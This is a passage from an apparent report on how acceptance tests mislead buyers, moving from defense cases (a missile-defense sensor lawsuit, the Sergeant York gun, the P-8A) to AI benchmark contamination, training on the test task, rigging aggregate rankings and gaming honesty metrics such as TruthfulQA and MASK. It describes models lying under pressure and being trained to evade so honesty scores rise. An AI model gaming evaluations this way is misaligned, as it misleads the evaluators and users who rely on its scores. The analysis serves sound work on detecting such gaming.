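GAO concluded that the contractors had disclosed the test's key results and limitations. Government officials said the companies had told them about all the problems in late August 1997, months before the written disclosures, but neither side could produce a record of those conversations. The contractors called the test a "success" and the sensor's performance "excellent" without defining either word. GAO found that the project office could understand the result from the reports as a whole, but that such subjective words made misunderstanding more likely.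 An official who read only the summary could have formed a much better impression of the test than one who read the April addendum.

#### Why the Justice Department did not join the lawsuit

In February 1996, before the flight, TRW engineer Nira Schwartz told the company that a planned addition to the software could not extract the features it needed from a target's signal. She demanded that TRW inform the Pentagon and Rockwell, whose business Boeing later acquired. TRW fired her in March. In April she sued under the False Claims Act, and later added allegations that TRW had misrepresented how its software performed in the flight test.

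The Justice Department investigates every such suit before deciding whether to take it over. In this case it relied mainly on two technical reviews. Nichols Research, which was already helping the Pentagon oversee the kill vehicle contracts, tested the software on simulated warheads and decoys. The software met Boeing's performance requirements in nearly all cases. But the simulated threat was simple, and Nichols had given the software perfect knowledge of the features it would encounter. Nichols had also planned to use the real flight data but did not because its resources were limited.

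A defense investigator doubted that Nichols could be objective, so the program office asked a group of scientists from federally funded research centers for a second review. The scientists found weaknesses but concluded that the software was well designed and worked properly. They ran it on flight data and got essentially the same results as TRW, but they used data that Boeing and TRW had already processed, along with the contractors' own reference data. One member told GAO that this was appropriate because Schwartz had not accused the companies of tampering with the raw data.

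GAO pointed out that neither review could prove or disprove TRW's claim about the flight. The second review was a replication that left out the disputed step, the choice of signals. If that choice produced the good result, another team that starts from the same signals will probably get a good result too. An auditor who rescored only the answers an AI vendor had selected would have the same problem.

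The Justice Department declined to join the suit in March 1999, and Schwartz continued without it. The department had also considered advice from two Army legal offices, one of which did not regard Boeing's bills for TRW's work as false claims. The other recommended staying out but kept few records of its reasons. The department's decision is therefore weak evidence that the software worked. It does show how much harder a False Claims Act case becomes when the dispute is about how to interpret a result rather than whether anyone measured it.

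Boeing became the lead contractor for the whole missile-defense program in April 1998 and then chose its rival Raytheon as the main developer of the kill vehicle, so Boeing's own vehicle was not the Pentagon's first choice.

### The Sergeant York gun

The Sergeant York was an Army anti-aircraft gun on a tank chassis, meant to protect armored units from low-flying planes and helicopters. Its contractor, Ford Aerospace, reported that it had met 18 of 26 specifications. This result was openly incomplete, but it was also hard to interpret because a count gives a minor specification the same weight as the ability to hit a helicopter. A buyer needs to know which eight specifications were not met.

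The program also cut reliability testing short. A weapon that breaks down often can get through a short test without failing. For example, a gun that fails at random, on average once every ten hours, has a 37% chance of running for ten hours without a failure but only a 5% chance of running for 30 hours.

The Army ordered production guns before resolving these doubts. In 1985, testers put the gun through simulated battles and live firing. The Pentagon's operational test office, which Congress had recently created to judge weapons under realistic conditions, found that the gun did not adequately protect friendly forces and was out of service too often. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger canceled the program that August, after the government had spent about $1.8 billion.

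The requirement was part of the problem, because Soviet helicopters had acquired missiles they could fire from beyond the gun's range of about four kilometers. Even if Ford Aerospace had met all 26 specifications, the gun would have struggled against these helicopters.

### The P-8A and the wrong requirement

The Navy's P-8A Poseidon is a patrol aircraft that Boeing builds from its 737 airliner. One of its main jobs is to find and attack submarines. The Pentagon gives each major weapon a short list of key performance parameters, the requirements it considers most important. For the P-8A, these included reliability, radios, self-protection equipment, and how many torpedoes and sonobuoys (floating sensors that listen for submarines) the aircraft could carry.

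J. Michael Gilmore, who directed operational testing at the Pentagon from 2009 to 2017, used the P-8A aircraft as an example of requirements that were too narrow. None of its key parameters required it to find a submarine, and he warned that it could satisfy all of them and still be unable to carry out its mission. The army's ECE requirement for its planning adviser is narrow in the same way.

Boeing did nothing deceptive here. The Navy had written the requirements, and anyone who read them could see what they left out. The requirements were also practical, because a contractor can control how many sonobuoys an aircraft carries. Whether the aircraft finds a submarine also depends on the crew, the ocean and the submarine's captain, and Boeing could reasonably object to a contract that tied its payment to all of these.

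Gilmore's office and the Navy's testers measured the P-8A's performance against submarines anyway. They found that it could search a small area effectively when it had a clue to the submarine's location, about as well as the older aircraft it replaced. It was not effective at searching wide areas of ocean, a weakness that the key parameters alone would not have shown. The Navy still deployed its first P-8As in late 2013 and planned to improve wide-area search with later upgrades.

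### What would have exposed each problem

A buyer can catch some of these problems by repeating the vendor's test, but not all of them.

| Case | Why the result misled | What the buyer knew | What would have exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northrop parts | False data | Nothing, until employees reported it | Repeating the same test |
| M16, before December 1966 | Easier conditions | Colt's had told Army officials | Repeating the test with soldiers' ammunition |
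| Missile-defense sensor | Selected data | The limits, at the latest by April 1998 | Analyzing all the signals |
| Sergeant York | Incomplete testing and reporting | That some specifications remained unmet | Finishing the test and listing the failures |
| P-8A | Wrong requirement | Everything, because the Navy wrote it | Testing the mission itself |

An independent tester would have caught Northrop easily. It would not have helped with the P-8A if it had been told to check the key parameters, and it would have passed the early M16s if the Army had given it IMR powder. Independence helps only if the tester can also choose the test conditions and ask for data the vendor left out.

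A defense buyer is made up of many people, so saying "the buyer knew" can also mislead. Army officials on the M16 committee knew about the powder, but a soldier in Vietnam or a member of Congress who heard that the rifles had passed did not. An official who has already approved a product may prefer a weak test to an embarrassing failure. The Army also urgently needed M16s for a growing war, and a strict test would have forced officials to choose between stopping deliveries and openly lowering the standard.

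The False Claims Act covers only some of these cases, and it does not help a buyer that receives exactly what it asked for. It worked against Northrop because insiders could show that the recorded results were false. Colt's could have answered a similar accusation by pointing out that it had warned the Army and that the Army had accepted the rifles.

### What five scandals cannot show

These cases show how a test can mislead, but not how often it happens. They are well documented because something unusual, such as a war, a lawsuit or a congressional inquiry, brought in investigators, who rarely examine an honest test of a good product. Some misleading tests also stay hidden. The Air Force never used its nuclear cruise missiles in war, so without the employees' reports it might never have learned that Northrop had faked the tests.

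Conviction records give a broader but still poor view. According to GAO, 28 of the Pentagon's 100 largest contractors or their subsidiaries received 38 criminal convictions for procurement fraud from October 1981 to June 1992. Another 92 civil cases involved 38 of the companies. Fraud was therefore not confined to a few small firms. But these figures cover every kind of procurement fraud, including bribery and kickbacks, and GAO did not count how many cases involved tests. They also omit the number of tests the companies carried out honestly, conduct like Colt's, which led to no fraud conviction, and undiscovered fraud.

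To estimate the true rate, an auditor would have to retest a random sample of accepted products under the conditions in which people use them. If one acceptance in 50 was seriously misleading, a sample of 150 would contain three such cases on average, with a 5% chance of containing none.

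## Studies of overfitting and contamination in AI benchmarks

AI researchers can retest dozens of models at once, whereas defense auditors seldom retest a product after the buyer has accepted it. The researchers write a new version of a well-known benchmark with different questions, run existing models on both versions and compare the scores. A model that scores lower on the new version may have overfitted, meaning that it or its developers adapted to the particular questions in the old one. The new questions may also be harder.

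### The remade image tests

By 2019, researchers had competed for almost ten years on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labeled photographs. Many had tuned their models by checking scores on the same test images over and over. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets from the same sources, following the original selection procedures. They split each model's score gap into three parts, which look like this when written with accuracies:

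$$A_S-A_{S'}=\underbrace{(A_S-A_D)}_{\text{adaptation}}+\underbrace{(A_D-A_{D'})}_{\text{difficulty}}+\underbrace{(A_{D'}-A_{S'})}_{\text{luck}}$$

*A_S* is accuracy on the old test and *A_S′* is accuracy on the new one. *A_D* and *A_D′* are the accuracies the model would have on unlimited images like those in the old and new tests. Only the adaptation term measures overfitting.

Every model did worse on the new images.

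| Test | Model | Old test | New test | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features, an older method | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

Chance could explain only about one point of the drop in accuracy on the new ImageNet set, which has 10,000 images. If years of tuning had caused the rest, the newest models should have had the largest gaps between their old and new scores, because they came from the most tuning, but their gaps were smaller than those of older models. Each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 and 1.1 on the new ImageNet, and the models' rankings hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. This comparison would not reveal adaptation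 that inflated every score equally, but equal inflation would not lead a buyer to choose the wrong model.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, worked out how the ImageNet copy had become harder. Its makers had matched old and new images by the share of human annotators who agreed with each label, but they had only about ten ratings per image. Engstrom and colleagues compare the problem to matching fair coins with two-headed ones. If someone flips each coin ten times, a few fair coins will land heads every time and look two-headed, but further flips will show the difference.

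Some confusing photographs entered the new test because they were rated highly by chance. With 40 annotators per image, average agreement was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues could not explain about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy. An army that wrote its own copy of benchmark X could make the same mistake and wrongly accuse a vendor of overfitting.

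### Why Kaggle contests showed little overfitting

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, provides broader evidence that repeated testing does little harm. Contestants receive the test questions without the answers and submit predictions for all of them. Throughout the contest, Kaggle publishes each entry's score on one part of the test. It reveals scores on the other part only at the end, and those decide the winner. A contestant who has overfitted to the public part will do worse on the hidden part.

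*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and hidden scores in 120 contests, each with at least 1,000 entries, and found little sign of overfitting. In all but one of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the two scores rose together almost point for point. Even in a contest with more than 24,000 entries, the public scores of the top 10% were only about one point higher than their hidden scores. Many gaps were larger than chance alone should produce, especially among top entries, so a small amount of overfitting probably occurred.

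The exceptions mostly had flawed tests. One had only 90 public questions, and another drew all its brain recordings from seven people.

Kaggle's rules may explain much of this result. Contestants never had the answers, so they could learn about the test only through their scores. Scores do leak information. Suppose that a contestant who knows nothing submits *k* random answer sheets for a test of *n* yes-or-no questions, reverses every sheet that scores below 50%, and combines them all by majority vote. The combined sheet's expected score is roughly

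$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. On a test of 1,000 questions, 100 sheets give about 60% and 1,000 sheets give about 79%. The contestant would still get only 50% on new questions. On a test of 200,000 questions, which is closer to the size of Kaggle's largest, 1,000 sheets give just 52%.

Kaggle also usually limits how many entries a team can submit each day. This slows the trick but doesn't stop it, because five entries a day for 60 days would still bring a guesser to about 67% on the 1,000-question test. The hidden final test removes the reason to try, because a team that overfits to the public part gains nothing from it and may lose the prize.

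Roelofs and colleagues question whether limiting test reuse makes results more reliable, and consider differences between the test data and later data a more pressing problem. They can't determine from their study whether limiting reuse helps, because every contest in it had a hidden final test, leaving none without one for comparison.

Researchers' habits may also limit overfitting. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, notes that competing models often make similar predictions, which limits the gain from trying many of them, as it does for a vendor's variants. Researchers also tend to publish only clear improvements. *The Ladder* (2015), which proposes a safer way to run leaderboards, explains that analysts who use a test only to check whether their latest model is well above the previous best learn too little from it to overfit much.

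More recent work on automated tuning suggests that the risk is real but far from universal. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined searches for the best training settings and found no overtuning in about 60% of them. Overtuning occurs when a search selects settings that do worse on new data than others it had already tried.

These findings are reassuring about a vendor that picks the best of many variants, but they provide little evidence about one that trains on the test. When a benchmark is public, the vendor has the answers, can test itself privately as often as it likes, and faces a hidden final test only if the buyer provides one.

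### Fresh questions for language models

Language models made contamination a bigger concern because they learn from huge amounts of internet text. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a new version of GSM8K, which was then a standard benchmark of grade-school math problems. Zhang, Da and colleagues paid people to write GSM1k's 1,205 problems without help from AI.

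"A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic" checks whether its new benchmark, GSM1k, matches the original, GSM8k, more thoroughly than most buyers could. People shown four GSM8k problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the new one 22% of the time, against 20% by chance. Other people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 GSM8k problems, so GSM1k was probably no harder.

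Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the copy. Nearly all versions of the Phi and Mistral models scored lower, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Several obscure models near the top of a public leaderboard did much worse on the new problems, which Zhang and colleagues describe as evidence of Goodhart's law. Uneven drops can mislead a buyer more than the ImageNet drops did, because a model with an 8-point drop can outrank a better model with none on the original benchmark.

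A model with an inflated score could still have real ability. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them, about as many as a model over 25 times its size.

The leading models may have had small gaps because their developers removed test questions from the training data, or because the models could solve new problems anyway. Zhang and colleagues lean toward the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company seems unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone.

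These results are now mainly of historical interest. Top models already scored above 95% on GSM8K in June 2024, so grade-school math is no longer useful for comparing strong models.

A successor, *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026), gave five models the same 80 programming problems to solve in Python and in five obscure languages, such as Brainfuck, which has only eight commands, and Whitespace, in which only spaces, tabs and line breaks count. The best models solved all the problems in Python, but the best result in any of the obscure languages was 11%, even after the model had seen error messages and revised its program up to five times.

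Sharma and Chopra attribute the collapse to unfamiliarity, because Python has at least 340 times as many public code projects as any of the five languages. But the inventors of these languages also deliberately made them hard to use, and human programmers would struggle with them too. The result shows that a high score in one format can be almost useless for predicting the score in another, at least for models from early 2026 and before. It does not establish that the models had memorized the Python solutions.

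### Training on rewritten test questions

A fresh copy of a benchmark can reveal a gap in scores but not its cause. Experimenters can be surer of the cause if they contaminate a model themselves. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) split benchmarks in half, trained a model on one half and tested it on both. They trained on the exact test questions in some runs and, in others, on rewritten versions with different wording or details but the same underlying logic.

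The model was Olmo 3, whose training data is public. The table gives its accuracy on MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories, and MBPP, a set of short Python problems. The last column gives its accuracy on a related benchmark, TrueDetective for MuSR and HumanEval for MBPP.

| Benchmark | Training questions | Half used in training | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
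| MuSR | Exact | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR | Rewritten | 85.8% | 86.2% | 29.3% |
| MBPP | None | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP | Exact | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP | Rewritten | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

The model gained about 20 points on MuSR questions it had never seen, so it hadn't simply memorized answers. It had learned how to do MuSR questions, but this did not help it with other mysteries. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization. The TrueDetective comparison is weak evidence for it, though, because the model scored close to chance on that benchmark throughout.

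Training on exact copies of MBPP problems appeared to cause memorization, since the score rose a lot on the half used for training and little on the other half. Training on rewritten problems taught the model something more useful, since its HumanEval score rose by almost 12 points. On a third benchmark, of logic puzzles, rewritten questions barely helped and one combination of changes lowered the score by more than 8 points, so a vendor can't count on paraphrases to raise a score.

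The MuSR result is a problem for a buyer that relies on held-out questions. Suppose the army publishes half of X and keeps the other half secret. A vendor that trains on rewritten versions of the public half might raise its score on both halves by the same amount. The army would see no gap between the scores and conclude that the adviser had improved. It could be right if officers' questions resemble X, but it could not use the secret half to check whether they do.

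Real training data contains a much smaller share of test material than these runs did. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore tried a more realistic amount, replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with rewritten MuSR questions, four for each question in one half of the test. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half, whose questions had not been used, than versions trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the clean version got worse between the fifth and tenth passes. All three models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may respond differently.

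#### Whether filters catch paraphrases

AI developers commonly try to remove test questions from training data by searching for matching text. OpenAI's method for GPT-4 looked for identical strings of 50 characters. Spiesberger and colleagues tested this and six other filters on pairs of matching problems they had found in Olmo 3's training data. They ran only five of the seven on CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, because the other two work only on code and CodeForces entries are mostly text. The best of the five removed 6.5% of the CodeForces matches, and the five together removed 10.9%. All seven together removed 0.6% of the matches for MBPP.

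*BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of how AI agents exploit shortcuts, cites a 2023 paper by Yang and colleagues that found paraphrases could get past text matching. Some developers now also search for text with similar meaning. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes checking 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meaning. This is practical for a small training set but would take much more computation for trillions of words.

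A perfect filter might also remove too much. By Spiesberger and colleagues' definition, every MBPP problem and 76% of CodeForces problems had a match in Olmo 3's data. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the match they show is ordinary code that a programmer would expect to find in any large collection of Python code. Calling this contamination makes sense if MBPP is supposed to test reasoning about new problems, but less sense if a buyer just wants a model that can write common functions.

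The search also found that at least 49.5% of the logic-puzzle test had been copied into one of Olmo 3's training sets. The error came to light because the developers publish their data, and they fixed it after learning of it.

### Practicing the task without the questions

A vendor can raise its model's score without leaked questions by training the model on the kind of task the benchmark tests. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, do not consider this misconduct. They compare it to altitude training before the 1968 Mexico City Olympics, which gave some runners an advantage and which the organizers did not prohibit.

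They tested 56 models on GSM8K and MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and fitted accuracy *A* to this equation, leaving aside random error:

$$A=\alpha\max(0,\log C-c_e)+\theta N+r$$

*C* is the amount of computing used in a model's main training, and *α* is how quickly scores rise with it. Models trained with less computing than *c_e* score *r*, the score expected from random guessing. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the newer models' lead over older ones trained with the same amount of computing. The lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

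Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained every model on the same practice material before testing it again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 math problems for GSM8K. Older models improved greatly and newer ones much less. The newer models' lead fell to half a point on both tests, too little to be statistically significant. The most likely explanation is that the newer models had already been trained on similar material.

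The same lead appeared on two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, when only the format changed. In the usual format, the tester checks which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation of the text, and newer models led by about one point or less. When the tester listed the options and asked the model to pick one, their lead grew to 12.0 and 11.4 points. Leaked answers are an unlikely explanation, since they should help in both formats. On MMLU, newer models' 7-point lead fell to under one point when the tester stopped listing the options.

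Officers won't usually ask the army's AI adviser multiple-choice questions, so an advantage in that format is of little use at headquarters. Training the adviser to write clear estimates from a map and a fuel table could help officers a lot, even if the vendor did it only to score well on X.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared models trained with equal amounts of computing. Their results do not show that AI progress was an illusion, because newer models often do as well as much larger, older ones and are therefore cheaper to run. The researchers found, for example, that Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters nearly matched Llama 2 with 70 billion. The study covered models from 2024 and earlier, so its figures are not estimates for current models.

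### How many datasets a developer must train on

Buyers often combine scores on many subjects into one ranking, which might seem harder to manipulate than a single test. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated the difference in difficulty. They treat the benchmark as an election in which each dataset is a voter that ranks the models. Training a model on a dataset is then like bribing a voter to rank that model first.

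For each model, they found the smallest number of datasets it would have to train on to reach first place. They assumed that the model would then score 100% on those datasets, that its other scores would not change, and that rival developers would do nothing. If the ranking uses average scores, the developer should start with the datasets where the model has the most to gain. It needs the smallest *k* for which

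$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}G_{(i)}\ge m\,\Delta$$

Here *m* is the number of datasets, *Δ* is how far the model's average is behind the leader's, and *G₍ᵢ₎* is the model's *i*-th largest possible gain.

Suppose that X has ten subjects of equal size, and that the planning adviser averages 78% and its best rival 84%. The adviser needs 10 × 6 = 60 more points in total to catch up. If it scores 60% on bridges and 65% on radar, perfect scores on those two would add 40 + 35 = 75 points. Training on just those two subjects would therefore be enough to overtake the rival and to meet a contract that required an average of 84%.

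Gordienko and colleagues applied four ranking rules to MMLU results for 22 models and to results for 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks. The table shows how many datasets the median model would need.

| Ranking rule | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
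| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Under pairwise majority, the winner must match or beat each rival on at least half of the datasets. Mean win rate is the share of models that a model matches or beats on each dataset, averaged across datasets. Mean win rate is the hardest to manipulate because a huge gain on one dataset can only raise the model's rank on that dataset, while in an average of scores it can make up for many weak subjects.

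A median model is far from first place, but the models a buyer is likely to consider would need less benchmark training to reach it. When the 22 models are ranked by average score on MMLU, three could take first place by training on five subjects or fewer, counting the leader, which needs no training. On BIG-Bench Hard, only about 1% of models could do so.

These figures depend on generous assumptions about what training achieves. Training on leaked questions may raise a score less than assumed and may lower other scores, so a real developer could need more datasets. It could also need fewer, because practice on one multiple-choice subject probably helps with the others.

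A drawback of mean win rate for procurement is that a bidder's result depends on who else bids, so the order of two bidders could change when a third withdraws. HELM, the project that supplied the MMLU results, used average scores for a new benchmark in 2025 partly because win rates depend on the models being compared. A contract with a fixed passing score can use win rates only if it also names a fixed group of models for comparison.

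### What detection can prove about a closed model

A buyer of a closed model can't inspect its training data and has to infer contamination from the model's behavior. The simplest evidence is a lower score on fresh questions. If a model scores 78% on a benchmark, and the benchmark and a new version of it each have 1,000 questions, chance alone would keep the gap between the two scores within about 3.6 points in either direction 95% of the time. A gap within that range could therefore be due to chance. A larger drop on the new version suggests that the benchmark overstates the model's ability, provided that the two tests are equally hard, but it doesn't show whether the vendor trained on the benchmark, practiced its format or picked a model variant that happened to score well.

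A model may show no gap between its scores on the old and new tests even if its training data was contaminated. It may be good enough to solve the new questions anyway, as Zhang and colleagues suspect of the leading models in 2024, or it may have learned tricks that work on both tests.

Testers can also look for memorized text. Zhang and colleagues measured how likely each model was to generate the GSM8K questions word for word. Models with a higher likelihood tended to have larger gaps, which suggests that some models' training data included the test questions. The relationship was loose, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36, so it can't prove that any particular model was trained on them. Zhang and colleagues say that to be certain, one would have to look at the training data.

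Oren and colleagues published a more rigorous method in 2024 that uses the order of a benchmark's questions. If the order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the benchmark should not assign the published order a higher probability than a random one. If the model assigns the published order a higher probability than each of 999 random orders, that is strong evidence that it trained on the benchmark file, because this would happen by chance only once in 1,000 tries. But the tester needs the model's probabilities for the text, which many vendors do not provide. A positive result also doesn't show how much the contamination raised the model's score or whether it was intentional.

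This method would probably not detect a vendor that shuffled or paraphrased the questions. Spiesberger and colleagues expect memorization tests in general to miss rewritten questions, because these tests usually depend on matching text. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider practice on the test task impossible to detect or prohibit effectively.

An auditor with access to the training data could prove much more, but still couldn't prove that a model is free of contamination. Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of Olmo 3's later-stage training data but only 1% of its initial training data, and processing that much took two days on eight specialized chips. The AI model they used to judge matches also missed about 30% of the CodeForces cases in which the training problem covered only part of the test problem or the reverse, so their counts are minimums.

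Some ways to get an undeserved score leave no trace in the training data. El Filali and Bedar warn that tests for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps, can reward guesswork when the instructions omit something the grader expects. Audits in 2026 found that some of these tests give high scores for unsolved tasks. *BAITBENCH* also points out that developers can learn about a test just by running it repeatedly. To detect that, the army would need the vendor's records of every test run.

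## Experiments on honesty scores and stated confidence

A vendor can sometimes raise a model's honesty or calibration score without using leaked questions or making the model more honest or better calibrated. Some tests give higher scores to models that know more, and others to models that say less. Researchers have examined what affects scores on several metrics that an agency might name.

### TruthfulQA

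TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions about which many people hold false beliefs, such as whether anyone can turn water into wine. A model does well if it avoids repeating these misconceptions. The test was meant for written answers, but many researchers use a multiple-choice version, in which one right answer appears with four or five wrong ones.

The AI researcher Alex Turner found that two simple rules score well on the multiple-choice version, even when the question is hidden. One rule is to eliminate any option that implies another. If only one answer is right, "the song is about smoking weed" and "the song is about smoking marijuana" must both be wrong. The other rule is to pick the option least like the rest. Turner calculated that the two rules together would get 79.6% right on a sample of 256 questions, against 22.4% for guessing. When Turner had a Gemini model apply the rules without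 seeing the question, it got about two thirds right. GPT-4, which could read the questions, scored 60% when OpenAI released it.

*New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* explains the cause. The benchmark's creators had written many answers as paraphrases of one another to help grade written responses, and the paraphrases became clues once testers began showing models all the options together. The creators issued a new version with only two options per question. They also found that models given no examples were probably not using these clues, so the older scores may be sound. A vendor could still teach a model to use the clues by training it on the format. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 95.5% after seeing 256 sample questions, when the best published score was 80.8%.

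The two-option version also has a weakness. *Judging by the cover* describes a simple statistical classifier that uses six features of an answer's style and ignores the question. It distinguishes true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Negation is the most useful feature, probably because the true answer to a question about a misconception is often a denial. A vendor could gain points by making its model favor denials. If an army used that model for planning advice, it might tell an officer that a sound bridge won't carry a truck.

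Even without these clues, TruthfulQA would measure accuracy rather than honesty. A model that sincerely states a misconception fails. The test also applies no pressure to lie, so a model that lies under pressure can still pass by answering accurately.

### How closely the scores follow general ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined how much safety benchmarks measure beyond a model's general ability. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting an improvement in ability as an improvement in safety. They combined 26 chat models' results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model, weighting the tests to best capture the differences between models. They then correlated the models' rankings on this score with their rankings on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and a negative correlation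 means more capable models tend to do worse on the safety benchmark.

| Safety measure | Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Capability score | 81.2% |
| Resistance to sycophancy | Capability score | −66.8% |
| Brier score on MMLU | Accuracy | 95.5% |
| Root-mean-square calibration error on MMLU | Accuracy | 20.1% |

For comparison, Ren and colleagues note that scores on the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests, have an 81.5% correlation. A TruthfulQA score therefore added little to what a buyer could learn from ordinary tests. A vendor could raise the score by offering a bigger model, which might be worth having, but the army would be paying for accuracy labeled as truthfulness.

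Sycophancy, the tendency to repeat back the answer a user seems to want, showed the opposite pattern, with more capable models doing worse. A military headquarters that chose an adviser by its TruthfulQA score might have ended up with one more likely to tell officers what they hoped to hear.

The Brier score rewards honest confidence, but it also depends heavily on how often the model is right. Ren and colleagues consider it useful for comparing ways of calibrating a single model but highly misleading for comparing different models. Root-mean-square calibration error, a close relative of ECE, mostly avoids this problem, but a vendor can score well on it by having the model report the same confidence for every answer.

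The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the correlations may have changed. The correlations also describe differences between models on the market, so a vendor working on one model could still improve its TruthfulQA score without improving anything else. Ren and colleagues add that a low correlation with ability doesn't make a benchmark good.

### MASK

A year later the same research group, working with Scale AI, published a test that scores honesty and accuracy separately. It is the work of Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*. The method works like this for the question of how much weight a bridge can carry:

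1. The tester asks the model about the bridge three times in neutral terms. If the answers agree, say on 30 tons, the tester treats that figure as the model's belief. For yes-or-no facts the tester also asks two indirect questions.

2. The tester then gives the model a reason to lie, for example by having it write a press statement for a builder who wants the limit to sound higher.

3. Another AI model reads each response and extracts the figure, and a program compares the figures. If the press statement gives 40 tons, the model has lied.

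4. The program separately compares the 30-ton belief with the true limit, which gives accuracy.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models on MASK. In the ten results they list, the share of cases in which a model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. In a group of 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 87.3%) but less honest (−59.9%). A vendor could not have raised its MASK score just by supplying a larger model, which is a clear advantage over TruthfulQA.

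There is also some evidence that the test catches actual lies. Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o afterward, without the pressure, whether it had told the truth. Its replies matched the test's verdicts 83.6% of the time, excluding evasive answers.

MASK's weakness is that its honesty score is the share of cases in which the model doesn't lie, so an evasive answer counts in the model's favor. No model in the study was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lie rate gives it an honesty score of 73.4%, so at least 27 of those points came from evasion or from cases where it had no consistent belief.

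Consider an adviser that tells the truth in 40 of 100 pressured cases, lies in 35 and evades in 25. It scores 65%, because only lies count against it. If the vendor trains it to evade in the 35 cases where it used to lie, it scores 100% but still tells the truth in only 40. The army gains something, because a vague answer about a bridge is less dangerous than a false one, but the adviser is no more likely to give a commander an unwelcome figure, which is what the army wanted.

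Inconsistent answers also help the honesty score, so a vendor could in principle raise it by making the adviser less reliable. If the adviser answers the neutral question with 20 tons, then 30, then 50, the test records no belief and can't count a lie. A buyer can detect both tricks by asking for accuracy and the separate shares of honest answers, lies, evasions and missing beliefs.

The rules for extracting figures leave another gap. MASK treats phrases like "some people say" as noncommittal, so an adviser that told an officer "some people say the bridge carries 40 tons" could mislead as effectively as a lie without losing points. Ren and colleagues also deliberately test only for false statements, so an adviser passes if it gives the right load limit but leaves out the bridge's flood damage.

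Measurement error would also be a problem for a contract with a strict passing score. When the researchers labeled 150 examples by hand, they agreed with the automated result in 86.4% of cases. With about one verdict in seven in doubt, a vendor that scores 74% against a requirement of 75% would have good grounds to dispute the failure, and one that scores 76% may have passed only because of which AI model did the judging.

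A vendor can start improving its honesty score legitimately with little effort. Adding an instruction to be "honest and truthful" raised honesty by 12.2% in one old Llama model and by 8.8% in a larger version of it. Officers benefit if the vendor keeps that instruction in the delivered adviser, but a vendor that uses it only during the test has tested a different product from the one it delivers.

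### Hallucination rates

A model hallucinates when it states something false as though it knew it. Many buyers would like a number for this, and Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, publishes one. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests recall of facts in fields such as law, health and software engineering. It defines the hallucination rate as

$$H=\frac{W}{W+D}$$

where *W* is the number of wrong answers and *D* is the number of questions the model declined or answered only in part. Right answers don't appear in the formula. The rate measures how often the model guesses wrong when it could have admitted that it didn't know.

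The table shows how three hypothetical advisers did on 1,000 questions, with no partial answers. The last column is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by ten, giving a scale from −100 to 100. Artificial Analysis calls this the net score.

| Adviser | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
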